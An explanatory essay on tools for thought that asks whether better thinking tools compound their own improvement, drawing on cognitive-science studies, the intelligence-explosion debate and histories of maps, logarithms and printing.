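# Tools for Thought and Self-Improvement: Do Better Thinking Tools Lead to Compounding Gains?

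## What does it mean for a thinking tool to improve its own making?

A tool for thought is an invented object, notation, method or program that helps people think, such as writing, maps, algebra, filing systems or computers. Some researchers call these tools cognitive artifacts. People use them for every kind of mental work, including designing new tools. For example, a programmer finds her text editor slow and clumsy, so she writes a better one that finds every use of a name at a keystroke and marks missing brackets as she types. A year later, she uses that editor to write an even better one. She finishes sooner than she would have with the old editor, or attempts something she would not have tried before. Over many rounds, the gains might build on one another, or they might shrink until a new editor is hardly worth writing.

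Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) trace the phrase "tools for thought" to the work of Kenneth Iverson, the creator of the programming language APL, in the 1950s and 1960s. Much of what helps people think is a habit, although the word "tool" suggests an object. In *Tools for Thought as Cultural Practices, not Computational Objects*, the designer and anthropologist Maggie Appleton gives the example of the Zettelkasten, a practice of writing single ideas on numbered index cards that refer to one another. Many people now keep their cards in note-taking software, and she finds it unclear how much of the benefit comes from the software and how much from the practice.

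Augmentation means using a tool that increases what a person can do while they still do part of the thinking. Automation means using a tool that does the task for them. An editor that marks a missing bracket augments a programmer, while a program that writes a whole function from her one-line description automates that part of her work. Michael Nielsen made a similar distinction in *Thought as a Technology*, a 2016 essay on the site Cognitive Medium. He contrasts interfaces that change which thoughts a person can have with "cognitive outsourcing", in which a person sends a question to a device and gets back an answer, such as the distance to the moon.

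Two more terms describe the programmer's situation. Tool-making ability is how fast and how well people can make better tools for thought with the tools they have. In a feedback loop, a better tool raises that ability, which lets people make a still better tool.

### From a loop to compounding gains

The case for compounding gains runs in four steps:

1. Tools for thought improve thinking.
2. Tools for thought are products of creative thinking.
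3. Improved thinking therefore makes better tools for thought.
4. Therefore the gains compound.

Few people would dispute steps 1 to 3 in some form. Together they establish a loop in which the products of tool-making feed back into it, but they don't establish how large that feedback is. Suppose the programmer's new editor saves her a month on the next one, which saves her a day on the one after that, which saves her a minute on the one that follows. All three steps hold in every round, but the later rounds save her almost no time. Step 4 needs the further premise that the gain from each round does not shrink.

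Suppose the programmer's tool-making ability starts at 100 points. If her first new editor adds 10 points, the next 5, the next 2.5, and so on, she improves with every editor she writes but never passes 120. This is bounded gain, meaning improvement that continues over many rounds but never passes a fixed total. The feedback ratio, which is the gain from one round divided by the gain from the round before, is one half in this example.

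If every editor adds 10 points, the ratio is 1 and there is no ceiling. This is steady progress rather than compounding, because 10 points is a much smaller improvement on 500 than on 100. Step 4 requires at least that gains do not shrink. For gains to compound like interest, each must be larger than the last. If each editor adds a tenth of the programmer's current ability, for example, the gains are 10 points, then 11, then 12.1. If the rounds also take equal time, growth is exponential, meaning that ability increases by a constant percentage per unit of time. Exponential growth can still be slow. At 10 percent a round and twenty years a round, ability takes about 150 years to double.

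Faster-than-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising. This can happen because each round of improvement brings a larger percentage gain, or because the rounds get shorter. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives an example of shorter rounds. He supposes that machines design computer chips, run on the chips they design, and double computing speed every two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. Chalmers adds that physical law would cut the series short. Human toolmakers would hit a limit much earlier, because each round includes the time people need to learn the new tool, and a faster tool does not make their brains faster.

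### Better at what?

Step 1 also conceals a gap. "Tools improve thinking" is true of a program that helps an accountant with tax returns. It may save her a week every spring and leave her exactly as able to design tax software as she was before, which is to say not at all. The loop closes only if the tool improves the particular kind of thinking that goes into making tools. (The accountant could spend her free week learning to program, or her firm could spend the savings on better software, but then the loop runs through a choice about time or money that the tool does nothing to guarantee.)

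Douglas Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute whose laboratory later tried to use its own tools to build better ones. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) recommended computer programmers as the first people to equip with new tools, partly because research on such tools consists largely of programming. He thought feedback was possible because his researchers were developing tools for people with complex intellectual problems, "a class to which they themselves belong."

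Matuschak and Nielsen reach a compatible view from building a system that helps readers remember what they read. They describe an "insight-through-making loop", in which original insights into a subject improve the tool, and work on the tool produces more such insights. They think it is extraordinarily rare for this loop to run at full speed, because researchers tend to regard building as mere implementation, while builders often do not understand research. Tools for programmers are an exception where the loop runs quite well, in part because many skilled researchers in that field are also accomplished makers. This is the judgement of two practitioners and is not based on a survey, but it is plausible that the loop runs best when the user, the expert and the maker are the same person. The programmer with her editor is therefore close to the most favourable example available, since most surgeons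 and historians, who also use tools for thought, depend on other people to build new ones.

### The person, the person with the tool, and the society

Anyone who claims that gains compound has to specify what quantity is growing before describing how it grows. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a critique of the idea that machines will improve themselves explosively, makes this the first component of any such hypothesis. For human tools for thought, there are at least three candidate quantities.

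One thing a thinking tool can improve is its user's unaided ability, which can be measured by taking the tool away and seeing what the person can still do. Appleton borrows a distinction from David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute between complementary and competitive artefacts. A complementary artefact teaches its user a skill that remains when the tool is gone. A competitive artefact does the work itself, hides how, and lets the user's own skill decline. Her examples are a compass, which makes a walker look up and relate a direction to the sun and the landscape, and Google Maps, which does not. She offers these as illustrations and reports no measurements. Language is the extreme case of a tool that stays with its user, since children learn words from the people around them and think with those words for the rest of their lives.

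Another candidate is the person with the tool, such as a programmer using her editor, measured by what the two can produce together. This can rise even while the person's unaided ability stays the same or declines. It is usually the quantity that matters for the feedback loop, because people use the current editor to design the next one.

The last is a society that inherits tools. Engelbart imagined a person with all the basic sensory, mental and motor capacities of a modern city-dweller who had grown up without the same background of knowledge and procedure. Such a person could not drive through traffic or request a book from a library. They would lack what a culture hands down, which Engelbart sorted into artifacts, language, methods and training. A society can improve in this sense without any change in the brains its members are born with.

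However, Matuschak and Nielsen point out that many tools for thought are close to public goods, since they cost a great deal to develop and little to copy. Adobe paid for the research behind its drawing program Illustrator, and the newer programs Sketch and Figma took over many of the ideas without a comparable investment. Copying spreads a good tool quickly, but it also weakens any company's reason to pay for the next one. So a society may be very good at inheriting tools but poor at the other half of the loop, inventing new ones.

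### Is a better notebook a better self?

The distinction between an unaided person and a person with a tool depends on where the person stops, and Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that this need not be at the skin. They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players rotate falling shapes to fit them into slots. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that rotating a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the choice of button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. They also found that players often rotate a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to deny that this is thinking, since everyone would call it thinking if it took place inside the head.

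They then extend the claim from processes to beliefs, which the philosopher Brie Gertler considers the more contentious part of their case. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere, and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers say Otto likewise believed it before he opened the notebook, because the notebook plays the part in his life that memory plays in hers. They base this mainly on three conditions: he rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily access its contents, and he automatically trusts what he reads there. They leave open whether he must also have consciously accepted the entry earlier.

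The objection most relevant to self-improvement is that real mental capacities are portable. Clark and Chalmers call this view the Naked Mind: a person's mind consists only of the abilities he can bring to any task, wherever he is. Otto's notebook doesn't qualify because he can lose it. They reply that reliable access is what matters, and that Inga can also lose access to her memory through sleep, drink or surgery, yet nobody says her beliefs vanish every night. This answers the claim that any risk of separation disqualifies the notebook. It is less help with the practical worry that Otto might never recover a lost notebook, whereas Inga's memory returns when she wakes.

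If Otto gets a better notebook, one with an index, he reaches the museum sooner, but on the Naked Mind view he himself has not improved. On Clark and Chalmers's conditions, he improves once he routinely consults the new notebook, finds things in it easily and trusts it. He does none of this on the first morning, so he doesn't improve until he has got used to the notebook.

Whether a tool counts as part of its user's mind does not affect whether gains compound. The programmer's next editor will arrive on the same date either way. But it does affect what counts as progress and what counts as harm. If the tool is part of the person, testing her without it is like testing her after an injury, and, as Clark and Chalmers suggest, interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If the tool is not part of the person, someone whose memory and judgement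 fade while her tools improve has got worse, however much she produces.

### From Bush to Good

The modern discussion begins with Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American science during the Second World War. His 1945 article "As We May Think" proposed the memex, an imaginary machine to help a reader store and find things in a record of knowledge that was growing faster than anyone could search it. Rheingold (1985) recounts how Engelbart, then a twenty-year-old naval radar technician, came across the article in a Red Cross library in the Philippines. In 1956, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier" by the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from many candidates, and that machines could amplify this power of selection as engines amplify muscle. In 1960, "Man-Computer Symbiosis" by the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership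 where people set the goals and computers did the routine work.

Engelbart made the loop a research strategy in which researchers would pursue the quickest gains first and use them to achieve later ones. He saw no particular reason why gains in intellectual effectiveness should not match those in personal travel since horseback and sailboat. This comparison is awkward for anyone hoping for compounding gains, because ordinary passenger travel speeds rose steeply until the jet airliner and have stayed roughly level since.

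The statistician I. J. Good described a loop that needs only machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines. According to Good's own note, reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*, the paper grew out of talks he began giving in October 1962. Engelbart's report has the same month on its cover, and both men noticed that their product would also improve the work of making it. But unlike Engelbart's loop, which depends on people learning each new tool, Good's needs no people after the first machine.

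Chalmers later set out the machine version as explicit premises: there will be machines as intelligent as people, then machines more intelligent than any person, and then machines as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The last step requires gains to be sustained from one round of improvement to the next. Thorstad argues that this step rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who takes the prospect of an intelligence explosion seriously, also treats Good's paragraph as a question about growth rates, asking how much more thinking ability a mind gains when it uses its present ability to improve itself.

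## How do writing, maps and notation change what people can think?

Step 1 of the argument, that tools for thought improve thinking, can mean that a tool makes a particular task easier or that it makes its user a better thinker in general. The case for compounding gains is much stronger if the second meaning is true. Tools help in at least four ways: they hold information, present a problem in an easier form, and let people try things out by hand instead of in imagination, and some teach a skill that people can still use without the tool.

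### Keeping information outside the head

To multiply 73 by 27 without writing anything down, a person has to work out that 7 times 73 is 511, remember 511 while working out that 20 times 73 is 1,460, and then add the two. With a pencil, she can write down 511, so she does the same arithmetic without having to remember one result while working out the next.

People stored information before they could write, but it took more effort. Appleton mentions that bards used metre and rhetorical patterns to make long stories easier to recite, which is how the *Epic of Gilgamesh* survived until someone wrote it down. People had to keep rehearsing such a poem to preserve it, which isn't necessary with a clay tablet that can lie unread for two thousand years.

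Objects can also enforce rules that people would otherwise have to memorise. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, tested this with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving three objects of different sizes among three places. Their version had three rules: move one object at a time, put an object only where it will be the largest, and take only the largest object from any place. Eighteen students each solved the puzzle in three forms. With oranges on plates, they had to memorise all three rules. With rings on poles, they memorised only the first two, because nobody can remove a ring from under another. With stacked cups full of coffee, they memorised only the first, because putting a small cup on a larger one would spill the coffee.

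The students found the oranges hardest and the coffee easiest by time, moves and errors, though the difference between the rings and the coffee was too small to be statistically reliable. Every error broke a rule that the student had to remember. The students also planned differently. In 16 of the 18 coffee games they moved the smallest cup to its final place first, which reduces the puzzle to two objects, but they made the equivalent move in only 11 of the orange games and 10 of the ring games. Zhang and Norman suggest that remembering rules uses up working memory that planning needs, and that the cups made the shortcut easier to see. This was a small experiment with a toy problem, but it suggests that storing information outside the head can help people find a better method as well as carry out the one they have.

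### Making the hard part visible

A tool can also change the form of a problem. Zhang and Norman (1993), in *A Cognitive Taxonomy of Numeration Systems*, use the same multiplication to make the point: 73 × 27 is easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same. In Arabic numerals the sum takes four products that most schoolchildren know by heart (3 × 7, 7 × 7, 3 × 2 and 7 × 2), plus some carrying and adding. In Roman numerals, writing four as IIII to keep things simple, it goes like this:

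- LXXIII times X is DCCXXX. The multiplier contains two X's, so double this to get MCCCCLX.
- LXXIII times V is CCCLXV.
- LXXIII times II is CXXXXVI.
- Put the three results together and exchange groups of small symbols for larger ones, which gives MDCCCCLXXI, or 1,971.

No step is difficult, but one number has six symbols and the other has five, so there are thirty pairs of symbols to multiply instead of four pairs of digits.

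Zhang and Norman explain such differences by asking which information a reader can see and which she must supply from memory. In the Arabic numeral 73, the shape of the 7 shows how many tens there are, and its position shows that they are tens. The ancient Greeks wrote 70 as the single letter omicron and 20 as kappa, and neither letter shows the basic value and the power of ten separately. To multiply 70 by 20, a person must find the power of ten in each number (one and one), add the powers (two), find the basic values (7 and 2), multiply those (14), and attach the power (1,400). By Zhang and Norman's rule, the positions of Arabic digits show the information for the first, second and last steps. The basic values and their product still come from memory, because the shape of a 7 does not contain seven of anything, but a Greek had to do all five steps in his head.

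Zhang and Norman analysed what each system requires and did not time anyone. They also compared Arabic numerals step by step with Greek ones, so their work does not settle the more famous comparison with Roman numerals. Schlimm and Neth (2008), in *Modeling ancient and modern arithmetic practices*, modelled procedures for adding and multiplying in Roman and Arabic numerals and concluded that the two are computationally similar, contrary to the usual view. Addition shows why this is at least arguable. To add LXXIII and XXVII, a Roman could put the symbols together and combine them without a table of sums. Five I's make a V, two V's make an X, five X's make an L, and two L's make C, the answer. Which notation is better therefore depends on the task and on whether the person has pen and paper, counters or nothing.

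Harry Beck's 1933 map of the London Underground is a cleaner case. The previous official map followed the city's geography and was becoming too complicated to read as the network grew. Beck gave up accurate distances and directions and showed only how the stations connect. Passengers mainly need to know which line to board and where to change, and they can trace both on his map. The information he left out does matter for other purposes. A visitor at Leicester Square who wants to get to Covent Garden can see that it is one stop away on the Piccadilly line, but not that it is only a few minutes' walk.

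Kenneth Iverson made the strongest claim for notation in "Notation as a Tool of Thought", a lecture published in 1980. He wanted notation to help people discover things as well as record them, and his main example was his programming language, APL. To find the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 5, someone can write the row 1 2 3 4 5 and, beneath it, the same row reversed. Each of the five columns adds up to 6, so the two rows together make 30 and one row makes 15. The same argument gives n(n + 1)/2 for the whole numbers from 1 to n. Iverson could write this proof in APL as a series of short lines of symbols, each with one small change from the line above, so a reader can check the argument almost by looking.

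Iverson also valued "suggestivity", meaning that an expression used for one problem brings another to mind. In APL, putting a plus sign in front of a row of five 2's adds them, which gives 10, the same as 5 × 2. Changing the plus to a multiplication sign gives 32, which is 2 to the power of 5. Someone who knows only that multiplication is repeated addition could discover powers by changing that one character. The evidence is a series of examples chosen by APL's designer, and many programmers have found the language very hard to read. Still, if notation leads people to ideas they were not looking for, it is the kind of improvement that step 2 of the argument needs, since inventing tools is creative work.

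### Acting in order to think

People also think by moving things around. Card players sort their hands, and Scrabble players shuffle their tiles to find words. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, call these epistemic actions, which are physical actions whose main purpose is to make thinking faster, easier or more reliable. They distinguish these from pragmatic actions, which bring a person physically closer to a goal.

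Their evidence comes from Tetris. It includes the finding Clark and Chalmers used, that players turn a shape much faster on the screen than in their heads. The estimate for turning a shape mentally, 800 to 1,200 milliseconds, comes from a pilot test in which three players judged whether two shapes matched. That time probably includes looking at both shapes and pressing a key, so the advantage of turning the shape on the screen may be smaller than it looks.

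Players' moves during the game are better evidence. If players decided where a piece should go before moving it, an L-shaped piece, which has four orientations, should need between zero and three turns, or 1.5 on average. Kirsh and Maglio's players turned it more often than that. They also started turning pieces too early to have decided first, occasionally within 100 milliseconds of a piece appearing, when most of it was still hidden above the top of the screen. Turning a half-hidden piece reveals its full shape 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting does. Players were more likely to do this when the visible part could belong to more than one shape. But when the column in which the piece appeared identified the shape, they turned it no more often than an unambiguous piece. Yet in interviews, none reported noticing that different shapes start in different columns.

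Kirsh and Maglio thought that good Tetris players exploit the screen more as they improve. In *Epistemic Action Increases With Skill*, Maglio and Kirsh followed two beginners through about 20 hours of practice each. The one whose results they describe in detail made unnecessary rotations with 4 percent of pieces at first and 7 percent by the end. In *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise* (2011), Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray doubted that this would hold for really good players. They ran two tournaments at a fan convention and analysed 173 games by 59 people. The players' best qualifying scores ranged from 867 to 236,305. The researchers counted apparent epistemic actions under five definitions of varying strictness. Under the two loosest, the more skilled of the weaker players made more of these actions, but the best players made very few under any definition.

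The two findings are easier to reconcile than the titles suggest. Destefano and colleagues sorted their own players into five skill groups, and they judge that Maglio and Kirsh's players would have fallen into the lowest two, even after 20 hours. Destefano's game also showed each piece in full from the start, so players had no reason to turn one just to see it. And keystrokes don't show why a player made a move. A player who slides a piece to the wall and back may be counting columns, or may have changed her mind. Most likely, acting on the screen helps learners most and stops being worthwhile once a player can do the same work faster in her head. If so, how much a tool helps depends on the skill of the person using it.

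### Taking the tool inside

People can learn to use some tools without having them at hand. The Japanese abacus, or soroban, has a rod for each decimal place, with one bead worth five and four beads worth one each. To add 48 to 27, a user starts with two tens, a five and two ones. She needs to add four tens, but the tens rod has only two unused one-beads, so she adds the five-bead and removes a one-bead, which leaves six tens. She then needs to add eight to the seven on the ones rod, which holds at most nine, so she takes away two ones and adds a ten. The abacus now shows 75. After enough practice, many users can do this with an imagined abacus, often while moving their fingers as if the beads were there.

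Giyoo Hatano and Keiko Osawa tested some of Japan's best mental abacus calculators in a study published in 1983. These experts could remember far longer strings of digits than ordinary people can, but their memory for letters and fruit names was unremarkable, so the memory skill they had acquired was specific to numbers.

Experts might be unusual people to begin with, so randomised trials of training are more informative. In a trial published in 2016, David Barner and colleagues randomly assigned 204 Indian schoolchildren, aged five to seven at the start, to learn the mental abacus or join a control group, and followed them for three years. The abacus group became better at arithmetic, but the training did not change basic abilities such as working memory. Children who already had good spatial memory gained the most. Other researchers have reported wider benefits of abacus training, for instance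 in reasoning and visual attention. The question is still in dispute, but the randomised evidence favours the view that the benefit is limited to arithmetic.

### Does literacy make people better thinkers?

If any tool improves thinking in general, writing should. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued, first with Ian Watt in 1963 and then in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977), that writing made systematic logic and criticism possible. A reader can put two statements side by side and notice that they conflict, which is hard to do when both are only spoken. Lists and tables, which hardly exist in speech, lead people to ask what belongs in each row and why. Walter Ong went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing restructures consciousness.

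Ong relied partly on interviews by the psychologist Alexander Luria in Soviet Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria asked peasants to reason from premises such as "in the far north, where there is snow, all bears are white". Many who could not read refused to say what colour the bears were on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, because they had never been there. People with some education usually gave the expected answer. But they had learned to read in classes, where teachers also ask questions they already know the answers to and expect pupils to go along with the exercise, so Luria could not tell whether the reading or the classes had made the difference.

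Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole could separate the effects of literacy from those of schooling by studying the Vai people of Liberia. The Vai have their own script, invented in the nineteenth century, with a character for each syllable. People learned it from friends or relatives, outside any school, and used it mostly for letters and private records. Other Vai could read Arabic, learned by studying the Qur'an, or English, learned in government schools. Some knew more than one script, and many knew none. In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole compared several hundred adults from these groups on tests of sorting, memory and logical reasoning, and on tasks closer to the everyday uses of each script.

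Literacy in Vai without schooling produced no general improvement in abstract thinking, memory or logic. English schooling had a clearer effect, especially on how well people explained the reasons for their answers. Vai readers did better on a few tasks that resembled how they used the script. They gave clearer instructions for a board game to someone who could not see the board, which is similar to writing a letter to someone who does not share the writer's surroundings. They were also better at understanding speech that the researchers had broken into separate syllables. People who had studied the Qur'an were better at learning a list that grew by one word at a time, which is similar to how many of them had memorised scripture.

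These results count against Ong's claim, at least if it applies to any person who learns to read. They count less against Goody's. Few books existed in the Vai script, and its readers had no libraries or scientific journals. A society that accumulates texts for centuries might develop logic and criticism even if literacy does little to change how a villager who writes letters thinks. Scribner and Cole also didn't assign people to learn a script, so those who chose to learn one may already have differed from their neighbours. Such differences could exaggerate the effect of literacy, which makes the absence of a general effect more convincing.

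### When the tool is gone

David Krakauer calls a tool complementary if it leaves people more able once it is gone, and competitive if it leaves them less able. In *Cognitive Artifacts*, Fast (2019) classes the abacus and Arabic numerals as complementary, and digital calculators and satellite navigation (GPS) as competitive. The abacus trial supports calling the abacus complementary, at least for arithmetic. Calling a tool competitive needs a different kind of evidence, because a driver who navigates badly without GPS may always have navigated badly, and may have bought the device for that reason.

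Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tried to address this problem in a 2020 study. They tested how well 50 regular drivers could find their way through virtual environments without help. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers and found that spatial memory had declined most in those who had used GPS most in the meantime. The heavier users had not reported a poorer sense of direction to begin with, which is evidence against the idea that people use GPS more because they are already bad at navigating.

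But with only thirteen people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to pass the usual test of statistical significance, so a study of this size can detect only strong relationships and tends to overestimate them. Nobody assigned the drivers to use GPS, so something else, such as driving less or failing health, could have changed both their habits and their memory. The result fits Krakauer's account of GPS, but it needs testing in a larger study, preferably one that assigns people to drive with or without the device.

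Even if the decline is real, many people would say that a lost skill doesn't matter if the tool is always available. The history of writing supports this view. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warned that letters would make people forgetful. He was partly right, since few literate people today could recite an epic, but hardly anyone regrets this because we have the books. On Clark and Chalmers's view, there may not even be a loss, so long as the person can rely on the tool as she relies on her own memory.

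One reason to keep a skill that a tool can replace is that tools fail, some of them when people need them most, as when a walker's phone dies on a mountain. But that is more a reason to carry a paper map than to give up GPS. A better reason is that people often need the skill to use the tool well. A driver with a rough idea of the route will notice when the device sends her to a town of the same name in another county. Someone who estimates 73 × 27 as 70 × 30, or 2,100, will catch a calculator entry that is wrong by a factor of ten. Similarly, a programmer who can't read code can't check what a coding assistant writes. Somebody also has to understand navigation well enough to build the next navigation system. That person need not be the driver, but if everyone gives up the skill, fewer people will have learned enough to try.

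Step 1 therefore holds in a more limited form than its wording suggests. The right tool can help a great deal with the task it suits. But the abacus did not improve children's memories, and the Vai script did not make its readers better at logic. The accountant whose tax program left her no better at designing software is therefore probably typical.

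## Have earlier thinking tools been used to make better ones?

A tool that helps with only one kind of task can still help people make better tools, provided toolmakers have to do that task. For example, surveyors need a table of sines to draw accurate maps, even though accountants have no use for one. If steps 2 and 3 of the argument are right, there should be many historical cases where people used one tool for thought to make another that they could hardly have made without it. Mapping and calculation are good places to look because people who made tools for them often recorded how they did it.

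### From triangles to maps of disease

Anyone who knows one side of a triangle and the angles at its ends can calculate the other two sides. In 1533, the mathematician Gemma Frisius explained how to map a country this way. A surveyor climbs a church tower and measures the directions of the other towers he can see, then climbs one of those and does the same. Suppose the two towers he climbs are 10 kilometres apart, and the direction of a third tower is 60 degrees from the line between them at the first tower and 50 degrees at the second. The angle at the third tower must be 70 degrees, so its distance from the first is 10 × sin 50° ÷ sin 70°, or about 8.15 kilometres. The surveyor can use that line as the base of his next triangle without measuring it on the ground.

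This method, triangulation, combines ancient geometry with tables of sines that astronomers had computed for astronomy. Willebrord Snellius used it in the Netherlands from 1615 to calculate the size of the Earth, and his result was between 3 and 4 percent too small. Around 1670, Jean Picard put telescopic sights on his instruments and came within half a percent. The Cassini family then extended the triangles across all of France. They fixed the positions of the main landmarks first, so that local surveyors could fit villages and rivers between them and a mistake in one valley did not carry over into the next.

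Sailors wanted a chart on which a constant compass course is a straight line. Gerard Mercator drew one in 1569 but didn't explain how to space the lines of latitude. At 60 degrees north, a circle of latitude is half as long as the equator, but the chart draws both at the same length, so it doubles east-west distances there. It has to double north-south distances too, or the directions will be wrong. In 1599, the English mathematician Edward Wright published a table of the correct spacing, calculated by adding up the stretch at every minute of latitude from the equator.

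In the 1640s, Henry Bond, a navigation teacher, noticed that Wright's figures matched a table of the logarithms of tangents, which mathematicians had computed for other purposes. James Gregory proved in 1668 that the match was exact. Chartmakers could then take the spacing from the existing table. This is an example of what Iverson later called suggestivity, and it is better evidence than Iverson's own examples because Bond had designed neither table.

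Once accurate maps were common, people could draw other information on them. In 1701, Edmond Halley published a sea chart with lines joining the places where a compass needle strays from true north by the same angle. William Smith's geological map of 1815 shows the rocks of England and Wales in colour on a base map by John Cary. In 1854, John Snow marked cholera deaths on a street map of Soho, which he used mainly to persuade other people. He already suspected the water, and the parish had removed the handle of the contaminated pump in Broad Street before he drew the map, although people often say that the map led him to the pump.

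All three men needed somebody else's map to make their own, but few of the new maps helped anyone get better at mapmaking. Smith's map helped landowners look for coal, but it didn't help later surveyors with triangulation. Maps led to new uses more often than to better mapmaking, unlike the programmer's editor, which is used to write better editors.

### From numerals to a calculating engine

Tools for calculation have more often been used to make better ones. John Napier, a Scottish landowner, published the first table of logarithms in 1614, after about twenty years of work. In the simpler form that Henry Briggs soon gave them, the logarithm of a number is the power to which 10 must be raised to get that number. The logarithm of 100 is 2, and the logarithm of 1,000 is 3. Their sum, 5, is the logarithm of 100,000, which is 100 times 1,000. So anyone with a table can multiply two numbers by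 adding their logarithms and looking up the number whose logarithm is the sum.

Multiplying 4,826 by 3,179 on paper takes sixteen products of single digits, plus the carrying and a sum of four rows. With a table, it goes like this:

- Look up the logarithm of 4,826, which is 3.68359.
- Look up the logarithm of 3,179, which is 3.50229.
- Add them to get 7.18588.
- Find the number with that logarithm, which is about 15,342,000.

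The exact answer is 15,341,854, and a table with more decimal places would give a closer result. Logarithms save more work as the numbers get longer. Multiplying two seven-digit numbers on paper takes 49 single-digit products, but with logarithms it still takes only three look-ups and one addition. Logarithms also turn division into subtraction and reduce finding a square root to dividing by two.

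Napier relied on positional numerals to build his table. He needed a long series of numbers, each smaller than the one before by the same tiny proportion, so he started at 10,000,000 and repeatedly took away one ten-millionth. In decimal notation, dividing by ten million means moving the digits seven places to the right, so each step is a single subtraction. Taking 1 from 10,000,000 leaves 9,999,999, and taking 0.9999999 from that leaves 9,999,998.0000001. In Roman numerals, every step would have required a laborious division. Napier also worked from astronomers' tables of sines, because sines were the numbers astronomers most often had to multiply. The Swiss instrument-maker Joost Bürgi devised a similar table independently and published it in 1620. Both men had the same numerals and the same kind of problem, so their inherited tools had probably brought the invention within reach.

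Johannes Kepler came across logarithms while turning Tycho Brahe's observations into tables of planetary motion. He devised his own proof of the method, published his own table of logarithms in 1624, and used logarithms in his *Rudolphine Tables* of 1627. From the *Rudolphine Tables*, he predicted that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun in November 1631, and Pierre Gassendi observed the crossing from Paris.

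But people who used old tables to make new ones also copied their mistakes. Adriaan Vlacq's 1628 logarithm tables were the source for many later ones. When Charles Babbage compared tables in the 1820s, he found the same six errors in Vlacq's book, in several later European books, and in one printed in China. In 1834, Dionysius Lardner, a science writer who supported Babbage, counted about 3,700 acknowledged errors in forty volumes of tables.

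Babbage wanted a machine to calculate and print tables without human help. His design used a method that table-makers already knew. The square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 differ by 3, 5, 7 and 9, and those differences always grow by 2. A person who knows this can continue the list by addition alone. The same method works for logarithms over short stretches, so a machine that could only add could make most of the tables people needed. To design the machine, Babbage invented another tool for thought, a notation for describing the action of machinery, because he found that he could not keep track of so many moving parts with ordinary drawings.

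Babbage's engine was a failure in his lifetime. The British government spent about £17,000 on it and gave up in 1842. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a Swedish father and son who knew of the design from Lardner's article, finished a working engine in 1853, but people went on making most tables by hand. In 1943, the US Army commissioned the electronic computer ENIAC to calculate artillery tables. Computers eventually made printed tables unnecessary.

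### A tool for copying tools

Printing contributed to both of these histories, because a printer could reproduce a map or a table far more cheaply than a scribe. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), the historian Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that printing changed how knowledge develops. Scribes added errors each time they copied a table or redrew a map, so such works tended to get worse over the centuries. Printers could make hundreds of nearly identical copies, so readers in different cities could compare the same page and send corrections for the next edition. The mapmaker Abraham Ortelius asked readers of his 1570 atlas for better maps and kept adding the ones they sent.

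In *The Nature of the Book* (1998), Adrian Johns replied that printing did not make books reliable by itself. Early printers pirated and misprinted books and altered them during print runs. A pirated edition of Galileo's 1610 report on his telescope observations appeared within months, with crude copies of his pictures of the Moon. Johns argued that readers trusted a book because they trusted the people who made and sold it, and that printers, booksellers and learned societies took a long time to earn that trust. The errors in Vlacq's table fit both accounts. Printing preserved the table well enough for its mistakes to reach China, but the mistakes remained until people like Babbage compared editions.

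Whether printing made societies more productive is a separate question. Economists had found no evidence of this in national productivity or income, so Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, looked at cities. He compared the growth of 205 European cities that acquired a press between 1450 and 1500 with that of similar cities without one, allowing for size, ports, rivers, universities and political institutions. Between 1500 and 1600, the cities with early presses grew by about 20 percentage points more. In the century before, they had not grown faster by a statistically significant margin.

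Printers might still have picked cities that were about to flourish. To separate the effect of the press from the printers' choices, Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg had set up his press. The recipe for casting metal type was a trade secret that spread outwards with men trained in Mainz, so nearby cities were more likely to get a press early. The method works if distance affected a city's growth only through printing. It gives a much larger advantage of 78 percentage points, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true figure could be close to zero or more than twice as large.

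The assumption about distance is also in doubt. *Rethinking “Distance From”* (Zhao, 2023) argues that neither printing from Mainz nor Protestantism from Wittenberg spread outwards in circles. Luther's writings usually crossed the Holy Roman Empire within a year. Because neighbouring cities resemble each other, distance from almost any point can seem to predict their outcomes, and Zhao's simulations often produced such false results. Dittmar had tried distances from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg, and only distance from Mainz had a significant effect on growth. This is somewhat reassuring, but the estimate of 20 points is safer to use, provided it is treated as a correlation that may partly reflect where printers chose to settle.

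Nearly all of the advantage from an early press was in port cities. Dittmar thinks this is because printing spread commercial skills. The earliest known printed mathematics book, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was for young men going into trade, and some later manuals contained tables for working out interest and tariffs. His explanation is plausible, but city populations cannot show whether merchants were thinking better or making better tools.

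### How a society keeps its tools

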